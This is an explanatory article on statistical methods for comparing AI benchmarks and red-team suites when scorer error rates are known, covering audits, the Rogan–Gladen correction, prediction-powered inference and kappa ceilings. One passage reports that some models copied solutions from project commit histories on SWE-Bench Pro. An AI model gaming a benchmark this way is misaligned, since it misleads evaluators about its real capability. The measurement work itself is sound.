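# Comparing AI benchmarks when their measurement error is known

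## When two benchmarks count as measuring the same thing

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, that is, a set of test cases and a rule for scoring a system's responses to them. Developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a language model can reason or write code. A red-team suite has the same two parts, but its test cases are attacks, which are prompts written to make the model do what its developer trained it not to do. Here, "suite" refers to both kinds. Several suites often exist for one named property, and their results often conflict. This can happen because the suites test different properties, or because they test the same property but the scoring is sometimes wrong.

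In an invented example, a developer runs one model through two refusal suites, each with 1,000 harmful requests, and counts how often the model gives harmful help instead of declining. The count is 170 (17%) on suite A and 88 (8.8%) on suite B. The gap is more than five standard errors, so chance differences in which requests each suite includes cannot plausibly explain it. Suite B's requests may be easier to recognise as harmful, or suite B may use a narrower definition of help. It is also possible that the model gives harmful help equally often on both suites and the verdicts contain different errors, since a true rate of 10% on both can produce these two figures.

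### The error rates of a scorer

A scorer turns a response into a verdict. It can be an answer key, a program's tests, a person, or a language model acting as judge, and all of these make mistakes. A case is positive if it has the property the suite is meant to detect, which in the two refusal suites is harmful help. Suppose careful reviewers read all 1,000 responses from suite A and determine whether each one is truly positive. Comparing their labels with the scorer's verdicts gives a table of counts, which are again invented.

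| | Truly positive (harmful help) | Truly negative (refusal) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer marks positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Scorer marks negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, π, is the share of cases that are truly positive, here 100 out of 1,000, or 0.10. The error rates come from reading down the columns. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of true negatives that the scorer marks positive, here 90 out of 900, or 0.10. Specificity is 1 − α, or 0.90. The false-negative rate, β, is the share of true positives that the scorer marks negative, here 20 out of 100, or 0.20. Sensitivity is 1 − β, or 0.80.

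Reading along a row gives the share of the scorer's marks that are wrong, which people easily confuse with the error rates in the columns. Of the 170 responses that the scorer marked positive, 90 are mistakes, which is more than half, even though α is only 10%. This share depends on prevalence, the proportion of responses that are truly harmful. If 500 of the 1,000 responses were harmful, the same scorer would mark 450 positive and only 50 of those would be wrong. The column figures would stay the same, provided that the new cases are no harder to judge than the old ones.

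Youden's J combines the two rates: J = 1 − α − β, which is 0.70 for suite A. A perfect scorer has a J of 1. A scorer that marks a random 30% of responses as positive has α = 0.30 and β = 0.70, so its J is 0 and its verdicts carry no information. Accuracy is a poor substitute for J. Suite A's scorer is right on 890 of 1,000 responses, but a scorer that called every response a refusal would be right on 900, despite having a J of 0.

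J also has a direct meaning for the published score. On average, the share of cases that a scorer marks positive is

α + J × π

so a rise of ten points in the true rate moves suite A's score by only seven. With a true rate of 10%, suite A's score is 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 17%. Now let suite B's scorer have α = 0.02 and β = 0.30, which makes its J 0.68. Its score is 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.10, or 8.8%. These are the two conflicting results from the opening case, and they come from one true rate. The two scorers have nearly the same J, yet one score is almost double the other. J shows how informative a scorer is, but nobody can work back from a score to the true rate without α as well.

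A positive is a correct answer in a capability benchmark but a successful attack in a red-team suite, where a high rate means that the safeguards failed. False positives therefore make a model look more capable than it is on a mathematics benchmark and more dangerous than it is on a red-team suite. For refusal suites, some papers report the share of requests that the model refused, while others report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the model met according to the scorer. Comparing the two requires first subtracting one of them from 1, which swaps that suite's α and β and leaves its J unchanged.

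### Reliability and validity

Random error varies from one run to the next and tends to cancel out. Language models usually sample their responses, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, and a judge model can give the same text two different verdicts. Systematic error shifts results in the same direction each time. Suite A's scorer produces both. Nobody can predict which refusals it will misread, but over a large sample it overstates the failure rate by seven points. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cases reduces the standard error from about 1.2 points to about 0.4, but the estimate stays near 17% when the true rate is 10%.

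Reliability is the share of the spread in scores between models that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. A benchmark is valid if its scores reflect the property it is meant to measure. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a textbook on evaluating AI systems, shows that a benchmark can be reliable without being valid. Many language models favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. Because this preference is consistent, a benchmark with many items susceptible to it can be highly reliable even though its scores partly reflect answer position, and adding more such items does not remove the bias. The book also describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose questions came from a popular tutorial site, so that models with that site in their training data got the top scores. By a formula in the book, doubling the length of a 50-item benchmark with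 a reliability of 0.80 raises its reliability to 0.89, but adding more of the tutorial questions would only measure memorised answers more precisely.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as regions on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Running one benchmark suite twice tests reliability, while comparing two suites with separate prompts and unrelated scorers comes close to testing validity. Two suites that rely on the same judge model fall in between. Their agreement is weaker evidence that they measure the same thing, because the judge may make the same mistakes in both.

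Campbell and Fiske asked for evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates with independent measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate too highly with measures of other traits. A test can fail for lack of discriminant validity alone. Their example is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness that used a different format. There was therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

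Two suites can also correlate highly because they share a method. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' general opinion of a child apparently affected the ratings far more than the trait they were asked to rate. We can therefore learn little from a single correlation between two suites without a comparison, such as a suite for another property in the same format or a suite for the same property in another format.

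### Choosing a common unit

Known error rates make it possible to test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Two suites count as measuring the same property if their disagreements can be explained by assuming that each case has one true state and each scorer errs at its known rates, α and β. Testing this requires pairs of verdicts on the same object, but two suites seldom share any test cases. For example, one may consist of requests for malware and the other of questions about poisons. The analyst therefore has to choose a common unit on which to compare verdicts, and that choice determines which question the comparison answers.

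The most direct option is to score the same responses under both suites' rules and compare the two verdicts on each response to test whether the rules measure the same property. α and β apply without adjustment and determine the expected agreement, which is the share of responses on which the verdicts would match if scoring error were the only difference. However, the scoring rules must work outside their own suite. A judge model's written instructions can cover any response, but an answer key fits only its own questions. This method also doesn't compare the suites' prompts, so two rules could give identical verdicts on every shared response even if one suite's prompts are about malware and the other's are about poisons.

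A release team or a regulator may care only about the decision. The natural unit is then one pass/fail verdict per model from each suite, and the question is whether the two suites pass and fail the same models. Suppose a model fails either suite when its ASR exceeds 5%. A model that refused every request would still score about 10% on suite A and about 2% on suite B, from false positives alone, so it would almost always fail A and pass B. Suite A's false-positive rate of 10% per response becomes nearly 100% per model, so the scorer's α and β can't be used directly as the verdict's error rates. Pass/fail verdicts also discard how far each model was from the threshold, and each model provides only one pair of verdicts.

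The remaining option is to run many models through both suites and correlate their scores, as Desai and colleagues did with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. This tests whether the two suites rank the models in the same order. The suites don't need to share prompts or scoring rules, so the method is practical on a large scale, but it can't detect some errors. If a scorer's α and β are the same for every model, its average score is a linear function of the true rate, which preserves the order of the models when the slope is positive. Suites A and B would then correlate perfectly, apart from sampling noise. Yet suite A's score would be at least eight points higher for every model, and under the 5% rule the two suites would lead to opposite verdicts on every model with a true rate below about 4%.

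Random noise lowers the correlation between two suites. Analysts undo this with the correction for attenuation, which uses the reliability of each suite. Comparing only models of similar strength can also make two good suites look unrelated because, as Campbell and Fiske warned, a narrow range on the trait in the sample lowers both reliabilities and correlations.

### Two limits of any such test

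When two suites disagree by more than their error rates allow, the disagreement does not show which suite is faulty, or whether either is. Campbell and Fiske listed several possible explanations for two methods failing to converge. Neither method may be adequate, or one may measure something other than the trait. The trait may also not be a single thing, in which case each test picks up tendencies peculiar to itself. This last explanation is plausible for AI suites, because their developers often define the concept loosely. Desai and colleagues point out that two reasoning benchmarks may rest on distinct but equally valid ideas of reasoning. Choosing between these explanations takes evidence from outside the pair. For instance, if one suite correlates highly with suites for some other property, it may be measuring that property instead.

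Agreement has its own weakness, because two different properties can occur together in every case sampled. Suppose one scorer checks for the wording of a refusal and another checks for usable harmful content. If every sampled response is either a flat refusal or a full set of harmful instructions, the scorers agree on every case even though they measure different properties. They would disagree on responses in which the model apologises and then gives the instructions, or agrees to help and then writes nonsense. A sample without such responses can't show whether the scorers measure the same property, however large it is.

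The same thing can happen across models. If the more capable models in a sample are also the better-behaved ones, a capability benchmark and a safety suite will rank the models alike. Researchers can address this by adding cases or models in which the two properties do not go together, but this works for only one rival property at a time. Campbell and Fiske argued that a researcher can show that a test overlaps little with measures of the other traits in the study, but cannot safely generalise beyond those traits. In their example, social poise is probably easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but a researcher would also have to distinguish it from leadership.

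## Measuring how often a scorer is wrong

Testing whether two suites measure the same thing requires α and β for each scorer, which developers rarely publish. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) point out in *Catching One in Five* that reports on judge models almost always give the judge's agreement with human ratings but omit the share of real defects it catches. These error rates therefore have to come from an audit, a review like the one of suite A's responses but usually limited to a sample.

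### Sources of scoring error

A wrong answer key mostly produces false negatives. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the answer to a problem is often a single integer. If the key is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong, and a model that makes a mistake passes only if it gives the same wrong number as the key. An error in the question has the same effect. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* mentions a public problem with a faulty statement. Several models had correctly solved the problem as printed, but the key held the answer to a different problem.

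Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real issues in open-source Python projects, and a model's code passes a task only if every hidden test succeeds. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task's description covers only one of the three bugs its tests cover. Both faults cause false negatives. Tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass, which causes false positives.

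Strict answer formats and token limits add more false negatives, because a model can do the mathematics correctly and still fail. A model taking FrontierMath must submit its answer as a Python function that has no parameters or comments and runs within 30 seconds. If the model reaches a limit of one million tokens before submitting, it scores zero.

Judge models produce both false negatives and false positives. In a red-team suite, a judge may score a response as a refusal because it opens with an apology, missing the harmful instructions that follow (a false negative). It may also score a harmless answer as a successful attack because the wording is alarming (a false positive).

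Copied solutions are harder to classify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Copied code that works is a correct answer, so the verdict is a true positive and the problem is the benchmark's validity. But an auditor who defines a positive as a task the model solved by itself would call the same verdict a false positive, so auditors have to settle the definition before they label anything.

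### Recent audits of benchmark tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults. Tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

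The selection also excluded tasks whose tests accept almost anything, because o3 would have passed them every time. The audit therefore provides very little evidence about false positives.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

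Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both percentages count those tasks as sound. Reviewing a random sample of 100 of them would have tested this assumption. If all 100 had been sound, the 95% upper limit on the share of broken tasks among the 445 would have been 3.7%, or about 16 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one author's audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's totals are higher partly because they include tasks whose main fault is lenient tests (4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents, 9.4% according to the engineers). Without those tasks, the totals are about 23% and 25%, near the top of the post's range.

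Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath in the same year. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, with results released on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. The hardest tier had a lower error rate (38%) than the rest (43%).

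### Why a share of flawed tasks is not an error rate

These percentages are not values of α or β, which are shares of responses, grouped by their true state. A flawed task leads to wrong verdicts on only some of the responses to it. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the best pass rate that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, but if the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound. The model with that pass rate must then have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark, even if it also passed every sound task.

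A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 200 have tests that are too strict and 50 have tests that are too lenient. A model writes correct code for 60% of the tasks of each kind. It therefore has 120 correct solutions on the strict tasks, and if the tests reject 90 of them, β, the share of all correct solutions rejected, is 90 out of 600, or 15%. It has 20 wrong solutions on the lenient tasks, and if the tests accept 10 of them, α, the share of all wrong solutions accepted, is 10 out of 400, or 2.5%. Neither rate is close to the 25% of tasks that are flawed. A model that more often guessed the function names the strict tests require would have a lower β on the same tasks.

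### Estimating the two rates from an audit sample

To estimate the scorer's false-positive rate α and false-negative rate β, the auditor draws responses at random from the full suite and has reviewers label them without seeing the scorer's verdicts. Suppose a model has given 1,200 responses and reviewers label a random 200. They label 60 as positive, of which the scorer marked 12 as negative, and 140 as negative, of which the scorer marked 14 as positive. The estimates are β = 12/60 = 0.20 and α = 14/140 = 0.10.

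Each estimate needs an interval. For k errors among m cases, with r = k/m, the Wilson 95% interval is

(r + z²/2m ± z √(r(1 − r)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m), where z = 1.96

This gives 0.06 to 0.16 for α and 0.12 to 0.32 for β. The interval for β is twice as wide because β is estimated from only 60 cases. The simpler formula, r ± 1.96 standard errors, fails when a scorer is always right or always wrong, because the standard error is then zero. Zhang and colleagues studied one scorer that caught 0 of 23 defects, and the Wilson interval for its catch rate is 0 to 14.3%.

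Reviewers' labels are also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label the same 80 conversations, and the two reviewers agreed on 72. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. When reviewers miss positives that the scorer also misses, the audit underestimates β.

Auditing only failed or difficult cases gives the wrong error rates. Suppose the other 1,000 responses in the example contain 300 true positives, of which the scorer marked 240 positive, and 700 true negatives, of which it marked 70 positive. An auditor who reads only the 690 responses marked negative will find 60 mistakes. The scorer missed every true positive in that sample and marked every true negative correctly, so the auditor would estimate β at 100% and α at zero. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, which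 biases the rates in the same direction, though less severely.

Selecting conversations by difficulty distorts the measured error rate even if nobody looks at the scorer's verdicts when selecting. Zhang and colleagues used an unusually large share of conversations with complicated, changing orders, where their scorer was weakest. They expect it to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic.

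Auditors can still oversample interesting cases if they record the sampling rates and weight the results. In the example, they might read 100 of the 310 responses marked positive and 100 of the 690 marked negative. If 23 of the first hundred and 9 of the second are mistakes, scaling up gives about 71 false positives and 62 false negatives in the full set. The estimates are then α = 71/699 = 0.10 and β = 62/301 = 0.21, close to the true values.

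### Why accuracy or F1 cannot replace them

Many papers validate a judge with a single agreement figure, commonly accuracy, F1 (which combines the share of actual positives found with the share of positive marks that are right) or Cohen's kappa (which measures agreement beyond chance). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that all three stay the same if the numbers of false positives and false negatives are swapped. The table shows one of their examples and the same example with those two numbers swapped.

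| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives marked positive | 40 | 40 |
| True positives missed | 10 | 20 |
| True negatives marked positive | 20 | 10 |
| True negatives marked negative | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| α | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| β | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| True rate | 50% | 60% |
| Published score | 60% | 50% |

Judge 1 overstates the true rate by ten points and judge 2 understates it by ten, so you can't tell the direction of the error from the agreement figures. As with suite A, high accuracy also means little when positives are rare. In another of their examples, a judge with 95% accuracy has a β of 50%.

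Some judges may also abstain, answering that they cannot assess a response. Rao and Callison-Burch compare dropping abstentions, counting them as negative and keeping them as a third category, and find that these choices measure different things. Counting abstentions as negative raises β and lowers α. Dropping them gives error rates only for the responses the judge did assess. An audit therefore has to treat abstentions the same way as the published score does.

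### Correcting a score with the Rogan–Gladen estimate

Once α and β are known, an analyst can work back from the published score to the true rate. A positive verdict arises in two ways. A share π of the responses are truly positive, and the scorer marks 1 − β of those. The remaining share, 1 − π, are truly negative, and the scorer marks α of those by mistake. The observed positive rate is therefore

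p = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

Collecting the terms in π gives p = α + (1 − α − β)π, which is the formula α + J × π again. Solving for π gives

π = (p − α) / (1 − α − β)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, the scorer marks 310 of 1,000 responses positive, so p = 0.31. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.20, the estimate is (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.30.

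The correction is only one point here because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. They cancel exactly when the true rate π equals α/(α + β), which is one third for this scorer. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. Suite A's scorer had the same error rates and gave a score of 17% for a true rate of 10%. A true rate of 80% would produce a score of 66%.

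Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected estimate. Let n be the number of scored responses, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of true negatives and true positives in the audit. The variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² α(1 − α)/m₀ + π² β(1 − β)/m₁ ] / (1 − α − β)²

The first term in the brackets comes from the limited number of scored responses, and the other two come from the audit. With n = 1,000, m₀ = 140 and m₁ = 60, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.38. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one error and one correct verdict to each audit count and make a similar adjustment to p, which hardly matters here. The usual interval for the raw score is 0.28 to 0.34, which doesn't account for the scorer's errors. In simulations with α = 0.30 and β = 0.10, Lee and colleagues found that the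 corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the raw interval almost never did, except near the point where the errors cancel.

The audit accounts for 72% of the variance in the example. Scoring an unlimited number of extra responses would narrow the interval only from ±7.8 points to ±6.6, so a larger audit is a better use of effort. Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of audit labels. When both error rates are small, the interval is shortest if

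m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) √(α/β) × m₁

For the running example, the recommended split is 122 truly negative responses and 78 truly positive ones. This gives ±7.7 points, a negligible gain over the ±7.9 from an equal split. The gain is larger at a true rate of 5% with the same scorer, because nearly all the errors are then false positives. In that case the recommended split (164 and 36) gives ±7.0 points, compared with ±8.6 from an equal split. In practice, auditors can't choose the mix freely because they learn a response's true state only by labelling it. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten cases of each type to get rough error rates before setting the allocation.

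In the running example, reviewers would do better to estimate π from their labels alone and ignore the scorer. The 200 labels give 60/200, or 0.30, with an interval of ±6.4 points. The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse because it uses the labels only to learn α and β and discards the fact that 60 of the 200 responses were positive. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives the better estimate. If α and β are equal and scored responses are unlimited, neither rate can exceed about 15%, and even then the correction helps only when π is near one half. None of the seven judge models they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the benchmark AlpacaEval.

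### Prediction-powered and bounded estimators

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels in a different way. The analyst averages the difference between the scorer's verdict and the true label over the audit sample and subtracts that from the published score. In the running example, 14 false positives and 12 false negatives make the scorer's rate too high by 2/200, or 0.01, so the estimate is 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30. A variant called PPI++ uses a weight λ to control how much the estimate depends on the scorer:

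π = (positive share in the audit labels) + λ × (scorer's rate on the unlabelled responses − scorer's rate on the audit sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels. The best value depends on the scorer's quality and the sample sizes; here it is 0.57. Another option is to fit π, α and β together to all the data by maximum likelihood.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each estimator. Its formulas give the following intervals for the running example, with 200 labelled responses and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

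| Estimator | 95% interval around 0.30 |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.8 points |
| Audit labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±4.9 points |
| Maximum likelihood | ±4.9 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen, because they make a different assumption about the audit. Chen and colleagues assume that the audited responses are a random sample from the same set as the unaudited ones. Lee and colleagues assume only that the scorer has the same α and β on the audited and unaudited responses, and let the prevalence differ between them.

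Suppose the audit came from an older collection with 100 true positives and 100 true negatives. With its usual error rates, the scorer would miss 20 of the positives and wrongly mark 10 of the negatives as positive. The average difference is then −10/200, or −0.05, and PPI gives 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36 when the true rate is 0.30. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays at 0.30, because α and β don't depend on the mix of cases. PPI is better for correcting one suite's score when there is a fresh random audit. Comparing two suites requires α and β, which PPI doesn't estimate, and the only audit data available may be old.

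Sometimes an analyst has only a range for each rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is highest when α is lowest and β is highest. With α between 0.06 and 0.16 and β between 0.12 and 0.32, a score of 0.31 is compatible with a true rate from 0.21 to 0.40, before allowing for sampling error in the score.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) builds such ranges into maximum likelihood by letting α and β vary only within set bounds. By default, the bounds are 75% credible intervals from the audit, so a larger audit gives tighter bounds. Such an interval will exclude the true rate about one time in four, which biases the estimate, but the method accepts some bias because the bounds also reduce the variance. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the alternatives tested. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence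 and estimates rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were few.

### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen estimate divides by J, so it becomes useless as J approaches zero. If α and β are both 0.45, J is 0.10, and a standard error of 1.5 points in the published score becomes 15 points in the corrected one, even with a perfect audit. The audit must also grow in proportion to 1/J². According to an approximate result from Lee and colleagues, a scorer that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case needs about three labels before the corrected estimate is less biased than the raw score, while one that is right 55% of the time needs about 110.

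The estimate is negative when p is below α. If the scorer in the running example marked 7% of responses positive, the formula would give (0.07 − 0.10) / 0.70, or −4%. Analysts usually report this as zero. The interval for α ran from 0.06 to 0.16, so chance could explain the result, and the true rate may be very low. If p were below that whole interval, the more likely explanation would be that the audited responses differed from those in the suite.

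Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the correction doesn't help. They used an automatic gate to pass or fail conversations with a chat agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them. With p = 0 the numerator is −α, so the estimate can't be above zero for any scorer with a positive J. In this batch the gate missed every defect and raised no false alarms, so β = 1, α = 0 and J = 0, and the formula becomes 0/0.

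A judge model also read the conversations and flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the cart's contents. It filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice, because its scoring categories covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. None of this could affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An audit of the judge's notes would have given a very different β from an audit of the gate, and only the gate's β applies to the gate's published failure rate.

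Zhang and colleagues also consider the case where a gate like this does flag some conversations. If it reported defects in 10% of cases, caught 18–22% of real defects and had a specificity of 95–100%, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. They treat this as an order of magnitude only, because nobody had measured the specificity and the catch rate counted recurring patterns of failure, while the formula needs a rate for individual turns.

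## How much two suites should agree if they measure the same thing

When both scorers' error rates are known, an analyst can calculate how often their verdicts should match. Suppose suites X and Y score the same 600 responses, of which 30% are truly positive. Suite X's scorer has the error rates from the audit example, αX = 0.10 and βX = 0.20. Suite Y's scorer has αY = 0.15 and βY = 0.10, so it raises more false alarms but misses fewer positives.

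This section assumes that the four error rates are exactly right and that the two scorers' errors are independent, meaning that among responses with the same true state, a mistake by one scorer doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The next section drops both assumptions.

### Expected agreement

On a truly positive response, the verdicts match if both scorers catch it or both miss it. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, giving 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. On a truly negative response, the verdicts match if both scorers clear it or both raise a false alarm, which gives 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Weighting the two figures by prevalence gives the expected agreement:

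π[(1 − βX)(1 − βY) + βXβY] + (1 − π)[(1 − αX)(1 − αY) + αXαY]

For suites X and Y this is 0.30 × 0.74 + 0.70 × 0.78 = 0.768. The same multiplication gives every expected count in the table.

| | Y marks positive | Y marks negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X marks positive | 135.9 | 50.1 | 186 |
| X marks negative | 89.1 | 324.9 | 414 |
| Total | 225 | 375 | 600 |

The two scorers measure the same property, and each is right on about 87% of the responses, but they should agree on only 77%. In about ten of the cases where they agree, both are wrong.

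Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, gives equivalent equations for two human raters. Gwet's α and β are sensitivity and specificity, which are 1 − β and 1 − α in the notation used here.

### The ceiling on kappa

Many papers report Cohen's kappa (κ) instead of raw agreement. Its purpose is to remove the matches that two scorers would produce by chance if their verdicts were unrelated. With pX and pY as the shares that each scorer marks positive,

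chance agreement = pX pY + (1 − pX)(1 − pY)

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suite X marks 31% positive and suite Y marks 37.5%, so chance agreement is 0.5475. The highest κ we should expect is therefore (0.768 − 0.5475) / 0.4525, or about 0.49.

Researchers often interpret κ using labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) lists 0.21–0.40 as fair, 0.41–0.60 as moderate, 0.61–0.80 as substantial and 0.81–1.00 as almost perfect. Two suites that measure the same property with these scorers would show only moderate agreement on this scale, which does not account for scoring error. Even if half of all cases are positive, two scorers with equal error rates must each be right 95% of the time to reach a κ of 0.81.

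*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies such labels to models that judge replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. One model had a κ of 0.56 with the human consensus, which the paper calls moderate. If the model and the consensus were each right on 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative cases, with independent errors, the expected κ would be at most 0.64, so 0.56 would be close to the maximum.

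### How prevalence changes both figures

Expected agreement between suites X and Y is 0.78 − 0.04π, where π is the prevalence, so it changes by at most 0.04 as prevalence varies. The upper limit on κ, however, depends heavily on prevalence.

| Prevalence | Expected agreement | Chance agreement | Highest expected κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.30 |
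| 30% | 0.768 | 0.548 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.498 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.752 | 0.532 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.744 | 0.650 | 0.27 |

When positives are rare, both scorers mark most responses negative, and most of their matches would occur even if their verdicts were unrelated. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by only a small margin, and the scorers' false positives remove much of it. Gwet's table shows this pattern for two raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Their expected agreement is 0.82 at every prevalence, but κ falls from 0.64 when half the cases are positive to 0.39 when 10% are positive and 0.07 when 1% are.

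*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the effect with yes/no ratings of 60 eyes. Two examiners agreed on 53 eyes, rating 52 "yes" and one "no", and κ was 0.18. Rearranging the 53 matches into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised κ to 0.77, although the examiners still disagreed on seven eyes.

Epidemiologists have long known that κ changes with prevalence even if the observers' error rates stay constant. For this reason, Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, preferred to estimate the error rates directly where possible. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, concluded that a reliability study should use a population in which the property is distributed much as it will be where the measurement is used. A κ from a validation set with equal numbers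 of harmful and harmless responses is therefore a poor guide to agreement on a red-team suite with a 5% attack success rate.

The prevalence table holds α and β fixed, which may be unrealistic. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, objected that critics of κ relied on a highly specific model of how people reach a diagnosis. For AI suites, prevalence usually changes because the model or the prompts have changed, and the new responses may also be easier or harder to judge. Calculating the ceiling then requires error rates measured on the new responses as well as the new prevalence.

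### Testing an observed agreement

Suppose suites X and Y actually agree on 70% of the 600 responses. If they measure the same property, agreement should be 0.768 with a standard error of

√(0.768 × 0.232 / 600) = 0.0172

The observed figure is 3.9 standard errors below the expected one, since (0.70 − 0.768) / 0.0172 = −3.9. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so scoring error at the known rates can't explain the disagreement.

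With 60 responses and the same 70% agreement, the standard error is 0.0545 and z is −1.2, so the result is compatible with the two suites measuring the same thing. The analyst could reject that hypothesis at the 5% level only if the suites agreed on 39 or fewer of the 60 responses. If their long-run agreement were 70%, a sample of 60 would lead to rejection about one time in four. Raising the chance of rejection to 80% would take about 320 responses.

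Calculating expected agreement requires a value for π, which the analyst can estimate by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to either suite's score. In this example, an error of ten points in π changes expected agreement by only 0.4 points. The same error has a larger effect when the scorers agree much more often on negatives than on positives.

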